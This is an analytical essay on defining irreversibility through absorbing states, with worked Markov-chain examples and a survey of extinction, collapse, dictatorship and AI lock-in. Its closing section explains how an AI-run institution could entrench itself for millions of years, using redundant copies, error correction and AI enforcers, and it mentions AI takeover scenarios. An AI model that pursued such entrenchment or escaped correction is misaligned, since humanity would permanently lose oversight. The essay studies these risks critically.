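# Absorbing states, ruin and non-ergodicity as a test of what is irreversible

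## Why irreversibility needs a dividing line

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects. The idea matters in medicine, economics and above all environmental policy, where treaties and statutes single out irreversible damage as a reason to act early. More recently, it has entered debates about artificial intelligence. Taken literally, however, the definition makes every action irreversible. One proposed solution is the absorbing-state test, which is named after a term in probability theory for a state that a process never leaves once it has entered. When deciding what to do, the test counts an outcome as irreversible only if there is no way back to an acceptable situation. Human extinction is the standard example. Another example is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain any real influence over the course of civilisation.

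Defenders of the test use two arguments. The first is that someone who keeps taking the same small risk of ruin, meaning the loss of everything, will almost certainly be ruined in the long run. The second comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme that starts from the fact that the average result across many gamblers can differ from what a single gambler experiences over time. Both rest on the assumption that the everyday idea of irreversibility needs to be made more precise.

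### The triviality objection

If "irreversible" means that the world cannot return exactly to how it was, then every action is irreversible, and so is every decision to do nothing. A broken cup still has a seam after it is glued, and even an unbroken cup is a day older than it was yesterday. Under this definition, a rule against irreversible actions forbids everything. A defender of the rule can relax it, either by allowing irreversible actions for a good enough reason or by treating an action as reversible when things can go back to more or less how they were. But unless the rule specifies what counts as "good enough" or "more or less", it can be used to permit any action.

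The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is permanent in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who takes an afternoon off work to play tennis can never get those working hours back. Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska waits five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil they would have had in those years. A government therefore cannot avoid irreversible loss by leaving the oil in the ground. Drilling may destroy a landscape, so the word "irreversible" can apply to the results of either choice. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) extended the discussion to public health and medical practice, and still concluded that the idea "remains poorly defined".

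In *Irreversible loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) states the most general form of the objection, which is that all processes are irreversible in a certain sense, so the notion of irreversibility is empty. Neither he nor Sunstein accepts this conclusion. Both think that people who worry about irreversible harm have something definite in mind, and that the task is to say what it is.

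One reason a dividing line is needed is that "irreversible" has several meanings. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, practically every real process is irreversible, since nobody can put both an object and its surroundings back exactly as they were. A doctor who calls a patient's paralysis irreversible means, much more narrowly, that the patient will not regain movement. In this medical sense, a sprained ankle that heals is reversible, even though the patient is older by then. An economist may call an investment irreversible when the firm cannot get its money back, as with a specialised factory that no one else would buy.

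Seen this way, the triviality objection applies a standard that suits physics to people who were using one closer to the doctor's. That seems a fair answer, but it leaves open what the standard is. For the doctor it is ordinary bodily function, which is widely agreed on. There is no such agreement for an ecosystem or a civilisation, and researchers who use the word often leave the standard unstated. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of the concepts. Of those, 74.7% gave no explicit definition.

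Buhr and colleagues found two senses of irreversibility in the same literature. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible over some period that matters to people, though it may reverse later. In the "categorical" or "terminal" sense, no reversal is possible at all, and extinction is their first example. The terminal sense is close to the absorbing-state test, but its boundary is less clear than its name suggests. The definition covers changes that are either technically or ontologically impossible to reverse, and the examples include heavy water pollution alongside extinction. Water that nobody can clean today may be cleanable in fifty years, so the term covers both changes that people cannot reverse yet and changes that nobody could ever reverse.

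### Why anyone wants a line

Lawmakers use the word "irreversible" rather than referring only to the size of a loss. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. American courts have added that agencies must prepare their environmental statements before making such commitments, since a study of the consequences is of little use afterwards.

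The concern behind these texts is that waiting to find out how bad a risk is makes sense only if people can still use what they learn. Sunstein calls waiting, the natural response to such uncertainty, "wait and learn", and contrasts it with "act, then learn", the attitude of those who emphasise irreversibility. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits until the harm is plain may be too late to prevent it.

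A mistake that people can correct does harm, but it also teaches them something they can use in the next decision. Most engineering, medicine and lawmaking has improved in this way. An irreversible loss can also teach whoever is left. When a species dies out, for example, conservationists may learn how to save the next one. The lesson disappears completely only when the loss removes the learner or everything to which the lesson could apply. A gambler who discovers that a game is crooked by losing their last coin cannot use that knowledge at that table. This gives some reason to look for the dividing line at losses that end correction itself, rather than at all irreversible losses.

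Sunstein instead offers two conceptions of irreversibility. The first rests on option value, the amount worth paying now to keep a choice open until more is known. For example, an investor may buy land containing gold that costs too much to mine, because owning the land lets them mine it if the cost falls. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned this into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should spend money or take early precautions to keep open the option of preventing it later. The second conception concerns goods, such as species, that are different in kind from whatever might replace them. It offers a way of thinking about such losses but doesn't recommend any particular policy.

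Neither conception supplies a dividing line. How much it is worth paying to keep an option open depends on the uncertainty and the stakes, so the first conception places the loss of a forest and the loss of a civilisation on the same sliding scale. Sunstein handles the worst outcomes separately, under a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which is instructive because permanent harm and catastrophic harm can each occur without the other. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, a talk at the London School of Economics, observes that filling in a local pond may be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, yet hardly anyone minds it as much. He concludes that an account of what is wrong with irreversible loss needs a theory of what future generations will value, and he adds that nobody knows which ideas of the good life they will choose to live by. For him that uncertainty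 is itself a reason to avoid narrowing their options.

The asymmetry between the two kinds of mistake is also an argument for keeping humans in control while AI systems grow more capable. Developers cannot yet verify that a system has the values they tried to give it, so proponents want humans to keep the ability to notice faults and retrain the system or shut it down. If humans permanently lost that ability, any other mistake in the system could become impossible to correct.

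### States, transitions and the gambler

The test's vocabulary comes from the mathematics of random processes. A state describes how things stand at one moment, in whatever terms matter for the question. A transition is a move from one state to another.

A gambler starts with three coins and wins or loses one each round. The state is the number of coins the gambler has. The house requires a stake of one coin and nobody lends, so a gambler who reaches zero can never bet again and stays at zero. Zero is therefore an absorbing state, which is a state that is never left once entered. One coin is a bad position but not an absorbing one, because the gambler can still bet and win coins back.

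Describing a process by coarse states considerably weakens the triviality objection. A gambler who goes from three coins to two and back to three has returned to the same state, because the description counts only the coins and ignores other changes, such as the later hour. An exact description of the whole world never recurs, but a coarser one can recur many times, which allows a real distinction between the states a process can leave and the ones it cannot.

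Somebody must choose how to describe the system, and that choice affects which states are absorbing. If the states are "this pond exists" and "this pond does not exist", and nobody can ever restore that pond, then filling it in leads to an absorbing state. If the state is instead the number of ponds in the district, digging a new pond undoes the change. The boundary of the system matters too. Zero coins is absorbing for the gambler at the table, but not for the gambler's life as a whole if a sister would lend them money and the house would let them back in. An absorbing state is not bad in itself. A gambler who swears off the game after reaching ten coins, and keeps the oath, has also entered a state they never leave.

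So the test needs a standard of what is acceptable as well as a notion of being stuck. Here, a recovery path is a sequence of steps, available to someone, that has a positive probability of leading back to an acceptable state, which need not be the original one. By most people's standards, a city that burns down and grows again with different streets has recovered. What counts as acceptable is a value judgement and can't be derived from probability theory.

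### The proposal in two strengths

With these terms the absorbing-state test can take a strong or a weak form.

The strong version counts only absorbing outcomes as irreversible in the sense that matters. On this view, any other harm, however large, should be weighed against benefits in the ordinary way, with no extra weight for being hard to undo. A spill that poisons a river for two hundred years would be very bad but not irreversible, so long as some path leads back to a living river. The strong version answers the triviality objection, since most actions do not lead to an absorbing outcome. But it excludes many cases that other approaches cover. Definitions based on the time or cost of recovery would classify the spill as irreversible, and Sunstein's regulators would pay to keep options open long before any absorbing outcome was foreseeable.

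The weak version keeps the ordinary meaning of "irreversible". It accepts that many losses may be irreversible and that their permanence may count against them, but holds that only absorbing outcomes override other considerations. On this view, a large enough benefit can justify losing a reef, but no ordinary benefit can justify entering a state from which nobody recovers. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors come close to this view when they reserve their precautionary principle for risks of ruin.

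The two versions are more independent than their names suggest. Someone could accept the strong version and reject the weak one by holding that extinction is the only truly irreversible outcome, but still weighing it against benefits in the usual way, as one very great harm among others. Someone else could agree with Spiekermann that the loss of the reef is irreversible and troubling, yet allow a veto only where humanity's survival is at stake.

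The weak version also has a problem with probability. Almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe. If the slightest chance of an absorbing outcome triggers the override, the rule again forbids almost everything, including doing nothing, and the triviality objection applies again. A defender therefore has to say how large the chance must be to trigger the override, or how to compare the chances that come with acting and with waiting.

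The strong version has no single author. It is better understood as the limiting case of a common attitude, that errors are tolerable so long as they leave room for repair. The AI company Anthropic expressed a similar attitude in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the accompanying announcement, describes the document as an account of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and as a crucial part of its training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, write that humanity need not get everything right about the transition to transformative AI, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes".

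The sentence states an aim, but Askell and Carlsmith do not specify what makes a mistake irrecoverable. Elsewhere in the document they treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, to be weighed with other considerations, and it does not rule out an action by itself. They count a harm's reversibility as one factor in its severity, alongside considerations such as its probability and the number of people it affects. Their discussion of illegitimate power mentions the probability of "quasi-permanent entrenchment", a situation that would be very hard to leave but perhaps not impossible. They also ask the model to give "appropriate weight" to how much worse unrecoverable situations are than bad but recoverable ones, and to accept a somewhat worse expected result in exchange for less variance.

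The document does contain vetoes, which Askell and Carlsmith call hard constraints. These are things the model must never do, regardless of instructions or arguments. One forbids taking part in an attempt to kill or disempower the vast majority of humanity, which is about as close to an absorbing outcome as anything a rule for an AI system covers. Others forbid writing malicious code that could do significant damage, or helping with attacks on power grids and water systems, though societies can recover from many such attacks. Askell and Carlsmith justify the list by several features of the harms, including irreversibility, severity and conflict with widely accepted values. They limit the constraints to flagrant cases, where the model knows that an action falls under one or thinks it quite likely, and leave less probable contributions to the same disasters to judgement.

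## What "no way back" means exactly

We can use Markov chains to distinguish exactly between the mistakes Askell and Carlsmith call "irrecoverable" and the entrenchment they call "quasi-permanent". A Markov chain is a process that moves between states in steps, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

### Absorption probabilities

Row i of the transition matrix P lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each state in one step, so every row adds up to 1. State i is absorbing if its probability of staying put, p_ii, equals 1. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, calls a chain absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and the process can get from every state to an absorbing one in one or more steps. The other states in such a chain are transient.

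For the gambler who starts with three coins and stops at ten, the numbers between zero and ten are transient. If the bets are fair, the chance of reaching ten before zero is the starting sum divided by ten, which is 0.3, and the chance of ruin is 0.7.

In an absorbing chain with finitely many states, the process eventually reaches an absorbing state with probability 1. For some number of steps m, the process has a positive chance of being absorbed within m steps from every transient state. Let p be the largest probability, over all transient starting states, of still being in a transient state after m steps. The chance of still being in one after 2m steps is at most p², after 3m steps at most p³, and so on. Since p is less than 1, these bounds approach zero. This result does not determine which absorbing state the process ends in.

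Listing the transient states first divides the transition matrix into blocks. Q holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and R holds those of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. Each absorbing state leads only to itself, so its row has a one on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These rows form a block of zeros and an identity matrix, I.

Multiplying Q by itself n times gives the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps. The sum I + Q + Q² + … therefore gives the expected number of steps that the process spends in each transient state, counting the start. This sum equals (I − Q)⁻¹, the matrix version of dividing 1 by 1 − Q. Each of those steps carries some chance of absorption, which R records, so the absorption probabilities are

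B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

The entry b_ij is the probability that a process starting in transient state i ends in absorbing state j.

### A world with four states

Suppose that each step lasts a decade and that the world is always in one of four states. A functioning world is intact but exposed to danger. A damaged world has collapsed but may recover. A secure world is permanently out of danger, and a ruined world never recovers. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

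| State in this decade | Functioning next | Damaged next | Secure next | Ruined next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Damaged | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Secure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Q consists of the four numbers at the top left, and R of the four at the top right. With only two transient states, the sum is also easy to do by hand. Let f be the probability that a functioning world eventually ends in ruin, and d the same probability for a damaged world. In the next decade each world either falls into ruin or lands in a state with its own chance of ruin later, so

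f = 0.95f + 0.03d + 0.005

d = 0.5f + 0.44d + 0.06

The solution is f = 0.354 and d = 0.423. A recoverable collapse therefore adds about seven percentage points to the probability of eventual ruin.

The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average time a world spends in each state before it ends up secure or ruined. A world that starts out functioning spends an average of 43.08 decades functioning and 2.31 decades damaged. Multiplying these by the chance of ruin in each kind of decade gives a total chance of ruin of 43.08 × 0.005 + 2.31 × 0.06 = 0.354. The damaged decades make up only 5% of the time but contribute 39% of the risk.

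A damaged world eventually either recovers, with probability 0.5/0.56 = 0.893, or goes straight to ruin, with probability 0.107. If it recovers, it is exactly as safe as it was before the collapse, so the setback's only harm is the chance that ruin comes before recovery. Someone who accepts the strong version of the absorbing-state test can still give weight to a reversible collapse, because it makes an absorbing outcome more likely.

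These are probabilities of *eventual* ruin, over a very long time. A functioning world has only about a 6.7% chance of ruin in the first century.

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an essay on long-term risk, builds larger chains of this kind, with extinction and interstellar settlement as the two end states. A follow-up, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, provides calculators where users can enter their own probabilities. Its rough estimates give civilisation today a 0.52 chance of becoming interstellar, which would drop to 0.23 after a fall to a preindustrial state. If becoming interstellar is all that counts, that fall would be 56% as bad as extinction. By the same measure, with security as the goal, the collapse in the four-state example is only 11% as bad as ruin.

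Much of the gap arises because the four-state example assumes that recovery fully restores the world's prospects. In the calculator's results, even a civilisation that has rebuilt its technology has only a 0.28 chance of becoming interstellar. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests reasons to expect such a decline. For example, the first civilisation to rebuild would probably have coal, but later ones might lack useful fossil fuels, and phosphorus could run out by the second or third attempt. A Markov chain can represent this decline only if its states include the number of past collapses, because its transition probabilities depend only on the current state.

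The calculators' author admits that the estimates deserve little trust. In a more detailed version, a preindustrial collapse comes out 44% as bad as extinction on pessimistic inputs and 17% as bad on optimistic ones. These figures only show what follows from people's guesses about recovery.

### Absorbing sets

A single state called "ruined" is a natural way to describe extinction, after which nothing more happens to humanity, but it describes permanent disempowerment poorly because human history would continue. Populations could grow and shrink, religions could spread and die out, and whoever or whatever was in charge could change its policies. The world would keep moving from state to state, but humans would never regain their influence.

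Such a world is in an absorbing set. A set of states A is absorbing if, for every state in A, the probabilities of moving to states in A add up to 1. The world can move between states inside the set but cannot leave it. Lancaster University's *Markov chains*, a set of lecture notes, defines the related idea of a closed class, a group of states that can all reach one another and "from which there is no escape". An absorbing state is a closed class with one member. Unlike those in a closed class, the states in an absorbing set need not all be able to reach one another. For instance, a disempowered humanity might later die out, and an extinct humanity could not return to being disempowered, yet both lie in the set of worlds where humans have no influence.

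The probability of entering an absorbing set doesn't depend on what happens inside it, so merging the whole set into one state, as the four-state example does, gives the same answer. But merging hides how good or bad life inside the set would be, which could vary enormously.

The literature on the long-term future describes several scenarios of this kind. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) considers the possibility that an artificial superintelligence takes over the world, or that an authoritarian leader hands control to one. Such a system could copy itself indefinitely and might settle other star systems, so the population could become very large. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after it had disempowered or killed humanity. It also notes that a society can be locked into a narrow range of histories that are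 full of change, such as cycles of boom and bust.

### Four ways of being stuck

"No way back" can mean any of four things, and a world can be stuck in one sense without being stuck in the others.

**No possible path** is the strictest sense. The probability of leaving the set is exactly zero, whatever anyone does. The ruined state in the table meets this condition by definition. A real state would meet it only if a law of nature, or something else, ruled out every sequence of events that could lead out.

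**No available policy has a path back.** A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The table above has no column for choices because it already assumes a policy. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixing the policy turns a decision problem into a Markov chain. The 0.5 chance of recovery depends on what people in a damaged world do, and a different policy would produce a different matrix. A state may therefore have an exit under one policy and none under another.

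Researchers studying how to manage the Earth's climate and ecosystems have made this dependence explicit. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, picture humanity in a boat carried along a river with sunny and dark stretches, where rowing stands for whatever people can do to change course. A trench is a dark region from which no amount of rowing leads back to the sun. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, define it as every state from which no available policy reaches the desirable region in finite time. Because this definition depends on which policies are available, a new technology can shrink the trench and the loss of an old one can enlarge it, even if the river stays the same. Heitzig and colleagues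 also count a route as a way back only if it withstands small random disturbances.

A route back is not much use for recovery if people don't know which route it is. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study robots that learn by trial and error. In one example, a robot can move to a place that certainly has a way home, but that way is equally likely to be either of two routes, and the robot can't tell which. Moldovan and Abbeel treat the move as unsafe because their rule requires a single return policy, based on the robot's beliefs, that brings it home with at least a set probability.

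Moldovan and Abbeel also show that labeling individual actions as safe or unsafe is not enough, because whether an action is a mistake can depend on what the robot does next. In another of their examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One then has an 80% chance of getting home whenever the experiment stops, while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit.

**A path of negligible probability.** A near-absorbing state has an exit, but the chance of taking it in any one period is tiny. If that chance is ε, the average stay is 1/ε periods. Suppose a ruined world in the four-state example has a one in a thousand chance per decade of returning to the damaged state. Security is then the only absorbing state, so every world eventually becomes secure with probability 1, and the probability of permanent ruin drops from 0.354 to zero. But a world that falls into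 ruin stays there for an average of 10,000 years before its first escape, and takes about 18,000 years on average to become secure.

A test based only on whether the exit probability is zero would therefore depend on a number too small to measure. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* avoids this by defining a "persistent state" as a set of exact states of the world that the world is expected to stay in for an extremely long time, whether or not it can leave. This definition seems better for practical purposes, though somebody has to decide how long counts as extremely long. Forethought reaches a similar view of lock-in and finds no clear boundary between locked-in outcomes and other lasting effects.

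A state can lead to ruin with certainty without being ruin itself. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome has probability 1 whatever treatment follows. A patient in a dead-end is still alive, and their condition may still change from hour to hour, so a dead-end need not be an absorbing state. But the dead-ends and death together form an absorbing set, and the patient loses the last chance of survival on entering that set, which can happen before death.

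For each treatment, Fatemi and colleagues estimated the patient's probability of death if all later care were the best possible. If that probability is 1 for every treatment, the patient is in a dead-end. They trained neural networks on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They concluded that dead-ends occur, and that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. But these estimates come from past records, and a patient's death after some treatments doesn't prove that every other treatment would have failed. A new drug could also make a condition that is now a dead-end treatable.

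The damaged state in the four-state world becomes a dead end if it loses its 0.5 chance of recovery and instead persists with probability 0.94. A functioning world's probability of eventual ruin then roughly doubles, to 0.7. Once the world is damaged, ruin is certain but takes 167 years on average to arrive, so anyone who waited for ruin before calling the outcome irreversible would be that late on average.

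A world can be in an acceptable state when its ruin is already certain. Heitzig and colleagues use the word "abyss" for a region from which the boat can no longer avoid ending up in a trench. In the version by Kittel and colleagues, parts of an abyss can be sunny, and a boat in the dark parts may return to the sun a limited number of times before it stays in the dark for good. Defining a recovery path as a route back to an acceptable state is therefore not enough, because this boat has such a route but cannot keep returning to the sun. For the absorbing-state test, the path should lead to an acceptable state from which ruin is not already certain.

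With this repair, whether a world counts as a dead-end can depend on whether the model includes a permanently safe state. If we delete the secure state from the example and add its 0.015 to the probability of staying in the functioning state, ruin becomes certain from every state. The functioning world is then also a dead-end by the medical definition, although it lasts nearly 1,300 years on average. If a model has no permanently safe state, a defender of the test has to set a time horizon and ask about ruin within, say, a thousand years rather than ruin ever.

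### Whose way back

The same event can be absorbing for one agent and a temporary setback for another. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. An engineer may be able to repair it, so a crash that is absorbing in a model of the helicopter alone may not be absorbing in a model that includes the engineer. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a short cut through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it. Destruction ends all future deliveries for that robot, but the company that owns it may be able to buy another.

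In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems which have to maintain themselves in the physical world might learn to adapt better and to care for others. In their framework, any agent is in a terminal state when its sensors, its means of acting and its policy no longer work, so it stays there whatever happens. Computer simulations usually restart an agent at this point, but Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that get no restart. They call terminality "agent-relative" because the agent itself has lost all capacity to act or recover, even though somebody else may restore parts of the system.

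They also say that an agent has lost its "integrity" once it is bound to enter a terminal state whatever its policy, which matches the medical dead-end. They treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. At the limit is a terminal state, which they describe both as infinitely irreversible and as one from which "no reasonable amount of time or energy" could bring the agent back. These descriptions differ, because the first rules out any way back, while the second allows one that would take an unreasonable amount of time or energy. The paper presents a framework rather than experimental results, so it supports the agent-relative view as a useful way to model the problem, not as a finding about how AI systems behave.

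Outside help can come before the disaster as well as after it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that must learn where some errors are permanent. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees rely on trying essentially every behaviour, which would include the fatal ones. Their agent can instead consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, they prove that both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the time it operates, so each becomes negligible per step. The absorbing states are still permanent, but the agent becomes much less likely to enter them.

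A claim that an outcome has no recovery path is incomplete until it specifies who might bring about the recovery. A company may rescue a broken robot, and neighbouring countries may rebuild a failed state, but humanity as a whole has no outside party to rescue it. Disempowerment is a harder case because the rulers of a disempowered humanity might be able to restore its influence at any time. Forethought regards cases like this, where those in power could change course but never will, as central examples of lock-in, and notes that a definition based on the impossibility of escape would exclude them. Such a regime is at most near-absorbing if recovery may depend on the rulers' goodwill, but if humans must be able to recover by themselves, it is absorbing for as long as the rulers hold power.

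## Which real outcomes have no recovery path

Writers on the long-term future usually treat human extinction and permanent disempowerment as two kinds of existential catastrophe. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose changing definitions appear in an online essay, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. In 2002 Bostrom called a risk existential if it could annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later and better-known definition covers the *premature* extinction of that life, and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for *desirable* development. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, and that end would be absorbing but not premature. The word "desirable" makes the definition partly a judgement of value.

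Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on improving the far future, describes catastrophes that humans could survive, such as a totalitarian world regime that never ends or a takeover by a superintelligent AI that preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas. Extinction is not sufficient because the definition concerns intelligent life from Earth, not one species. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humans might gradually evolve into another species or give way to beings they had created. If those successors were intelligent and sentient, human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

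### Human extinction

Extinction is about as clear an example as there could be of an outcome humanity can't recover from, because nobody would be left to carry out the recovery. But Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If that is right, no real outcome is irreversible in the strictest sense, and the test has to ignore recoveries this improbable.

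A more serious objection is that intelligent life could evolve again. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) asks whether people today can make a predictable difference to the far future. He calls events that would cancel such a difference "exogenous nullifying events". A negative one, such as a war or pandemic, destroys a civilisation that an earlier effort had saved. A positive one brings a civilisation into existence where there was none. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or elsewhere, or an expanding civilisation might arrive from far away.

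Suppose negative events occur at an average rate of a per year and positive ones at a rate of b. The probability that neither kind has occurred after t years is e^(−rt), where r = a + b. Until one occurs, it still matters whether humanity survived the earlier danger. After that, it no longer matters in Tarsney's model, because the event determines whether the world has a civilisation. The absence of civilisation is absorbing only if b is zero.

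Tarsney regards r as the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, as published in *Synthese*, he compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health. Under mostly cautious assumptions, and if humans eventually settle other stars, reducing existential risk does more expected good when r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. He does not estimate how much of r would come from new civilisations.

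There are reasons to expect that another species would build a civilisation if humans died out. Tarsney estimates that the Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in some 500 million years, and if apes and crows survived, evolution would not have to start from scratch. But only one species on Earth is known to have built a civilisation, and Greaves lists the origin of intelligence among the steps that may have been very unlikely. Nobody knows how often such a species arises. If the average is once in a billion years, the chance of another within 500 million years is 39%, and if it is once in ten billion years, the chance is 5%.

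It is also unclear whether a new intelligent species would count as a recovery. Greaves argues that an unrelated alien civilisation would not make the extinction of Earth's intelligent life less catastrophic, since the same value would be lost. A species that later evolved on Earth is a harder case, because it would also be intelligent life originating on Earth. Extinction is therefore absorbing for humanity and its descendants, but perhaps not for intelligent life on Earth.

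### Collapse with survivors

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation. Collapse becomes irreversible when the survivors permanently lose what they need for a viable civilised future.

The best argument that a collapse could be permanent is that the survivors would inherit a poorer planet. Easily mined fuel and phosphorus would be scarce, and a changed climate might have permanently reduced the number of people Earth could feed. But people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so some would probably keep useful skills. Survivors would also have a very long time to try to rebuild.

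How much that time helps the survivors depends on their risk of dying out before they rebuild. Suppose they have a one in a thousand chance of rebuilding in each century and a one in ten thousand chance of dying out. They will eventually rebuild with probability 91%, after about 90,000 years on average. If their chance of dying out is instead one in a hundred per century, the probability of rebuilding falls to 9%. A collapse can therefore last extremely long without being absorbing, and a small population in a dangerous world may have little chance of recovering even if it knows how to rebuild.

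Sienicki and Sienicki caution that past societies' recovery from terrible disasters does not guarantee recovery from a future one. No past collapse was both global and preceded by the depletion of the richest mines. On present evidence, collapse with survivors is best treated as a damaged state from which recovery is uncertain, unless someone can show why rebuilding would be impossible.

### A stable world dictatorship

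A world dictatorship might be harder to end than past dictatorships. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel and their officials lose faith, which are good reasons to expect any dictatorship to end. But many past regimes fell to foreign armies or lost out to richer neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours. It might also have far better surveillance than any earlier state.

Such a regime would need to be extraordinarily secure to last. If its chance of falling were one in a thousand each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Greaves describes a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a regime has around a 1% chance of being overthrown at some point and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. If humanity lasted another million years, the regime's average risk of being overthrown would be about one in a hundred million per year.

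This regime is not strictly absorbing, but Greaves still counts it as an existential catastrophe. If humanity's "potential" means the best future that remains possible, the takeover destroys none of it, since people may still escape and reach that future. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures. If the expected value was 1 before the takeover, and extinction and lasting dictatorship are both worth 0, the takeover reduces it to about 0.01. This 99% loss exceeds the threshold Greaves suggests, which is 90% or even 50%.

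An enormous loss can also be temporary. In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates a vast number of people who live in torment, but by 2200 life has returned to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from human extinction. Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases. The absorbing-state test would exclude them without that condition.

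A dictatorship can become permanent even if its hold on power is fragile at first. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures power for ten years and uses that time to find ways of holding it for twenty more. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any intellectual work a human can, arrives during those years, the dictator may be able to use it to stay in power indefinitely.

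Settling other stars might not provide an escape from tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems could be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and defenders could threaten to destroy what an invader wanted. That would protect a tyranny from liberators, but it would also protect a colony that managed to break away.

### Permanent disempowerment by AI

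AI could also take power from humans altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that depending on AI systems, or handing decisions to them for a time, is not permanent disempowerment. Many small transfers of authority could add up to it, even without an initial disaster.

"AGI and Lock-In" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the main technical argument that a regime run by AI could last. The argument applies whether the AI systems serve their own goals or a human ruler's. Earlier regimes had to pass on their aims through people, who die, forget and disagree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let an institution avoid all three problems.

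The institution could start by storing its values in far more detail than a written constitution allows, perhaps as a complete digital mind that could judge new cases as the founders would have. Digital copying would preserve that mind exactly. Suppose the institution keeps three copies, and a given bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any one copy between checks. At each check, the institution compares the copies and restores the majority value. The bit is then lost only if it flips in at least two copies between checks, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, it would have to flip in at least three, and the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷. Keeping the copies far apart would protect them from local disasters.

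The institution must also enforce the values it stores. AI systems could do this without aging, and the institution could copy them to make more. If their goals seemed to have drifted, it could load the original version and compare the two. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it.

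Those two exceptions are broad. A catastrophe could destroy every copy, rebels might find a weakness, an alien civilisation might arrive, or the institution might decide to change. The error-correction calculation also depends on the copies failing independently. A flaw in the original design would be in every copy, and error correction would preserve it. The argument also requires AI systems that reliably pursue the chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

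In an earlier essay, *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but it shows only that such stability is technically possible, not that anyone will achieve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and rates some kind of lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

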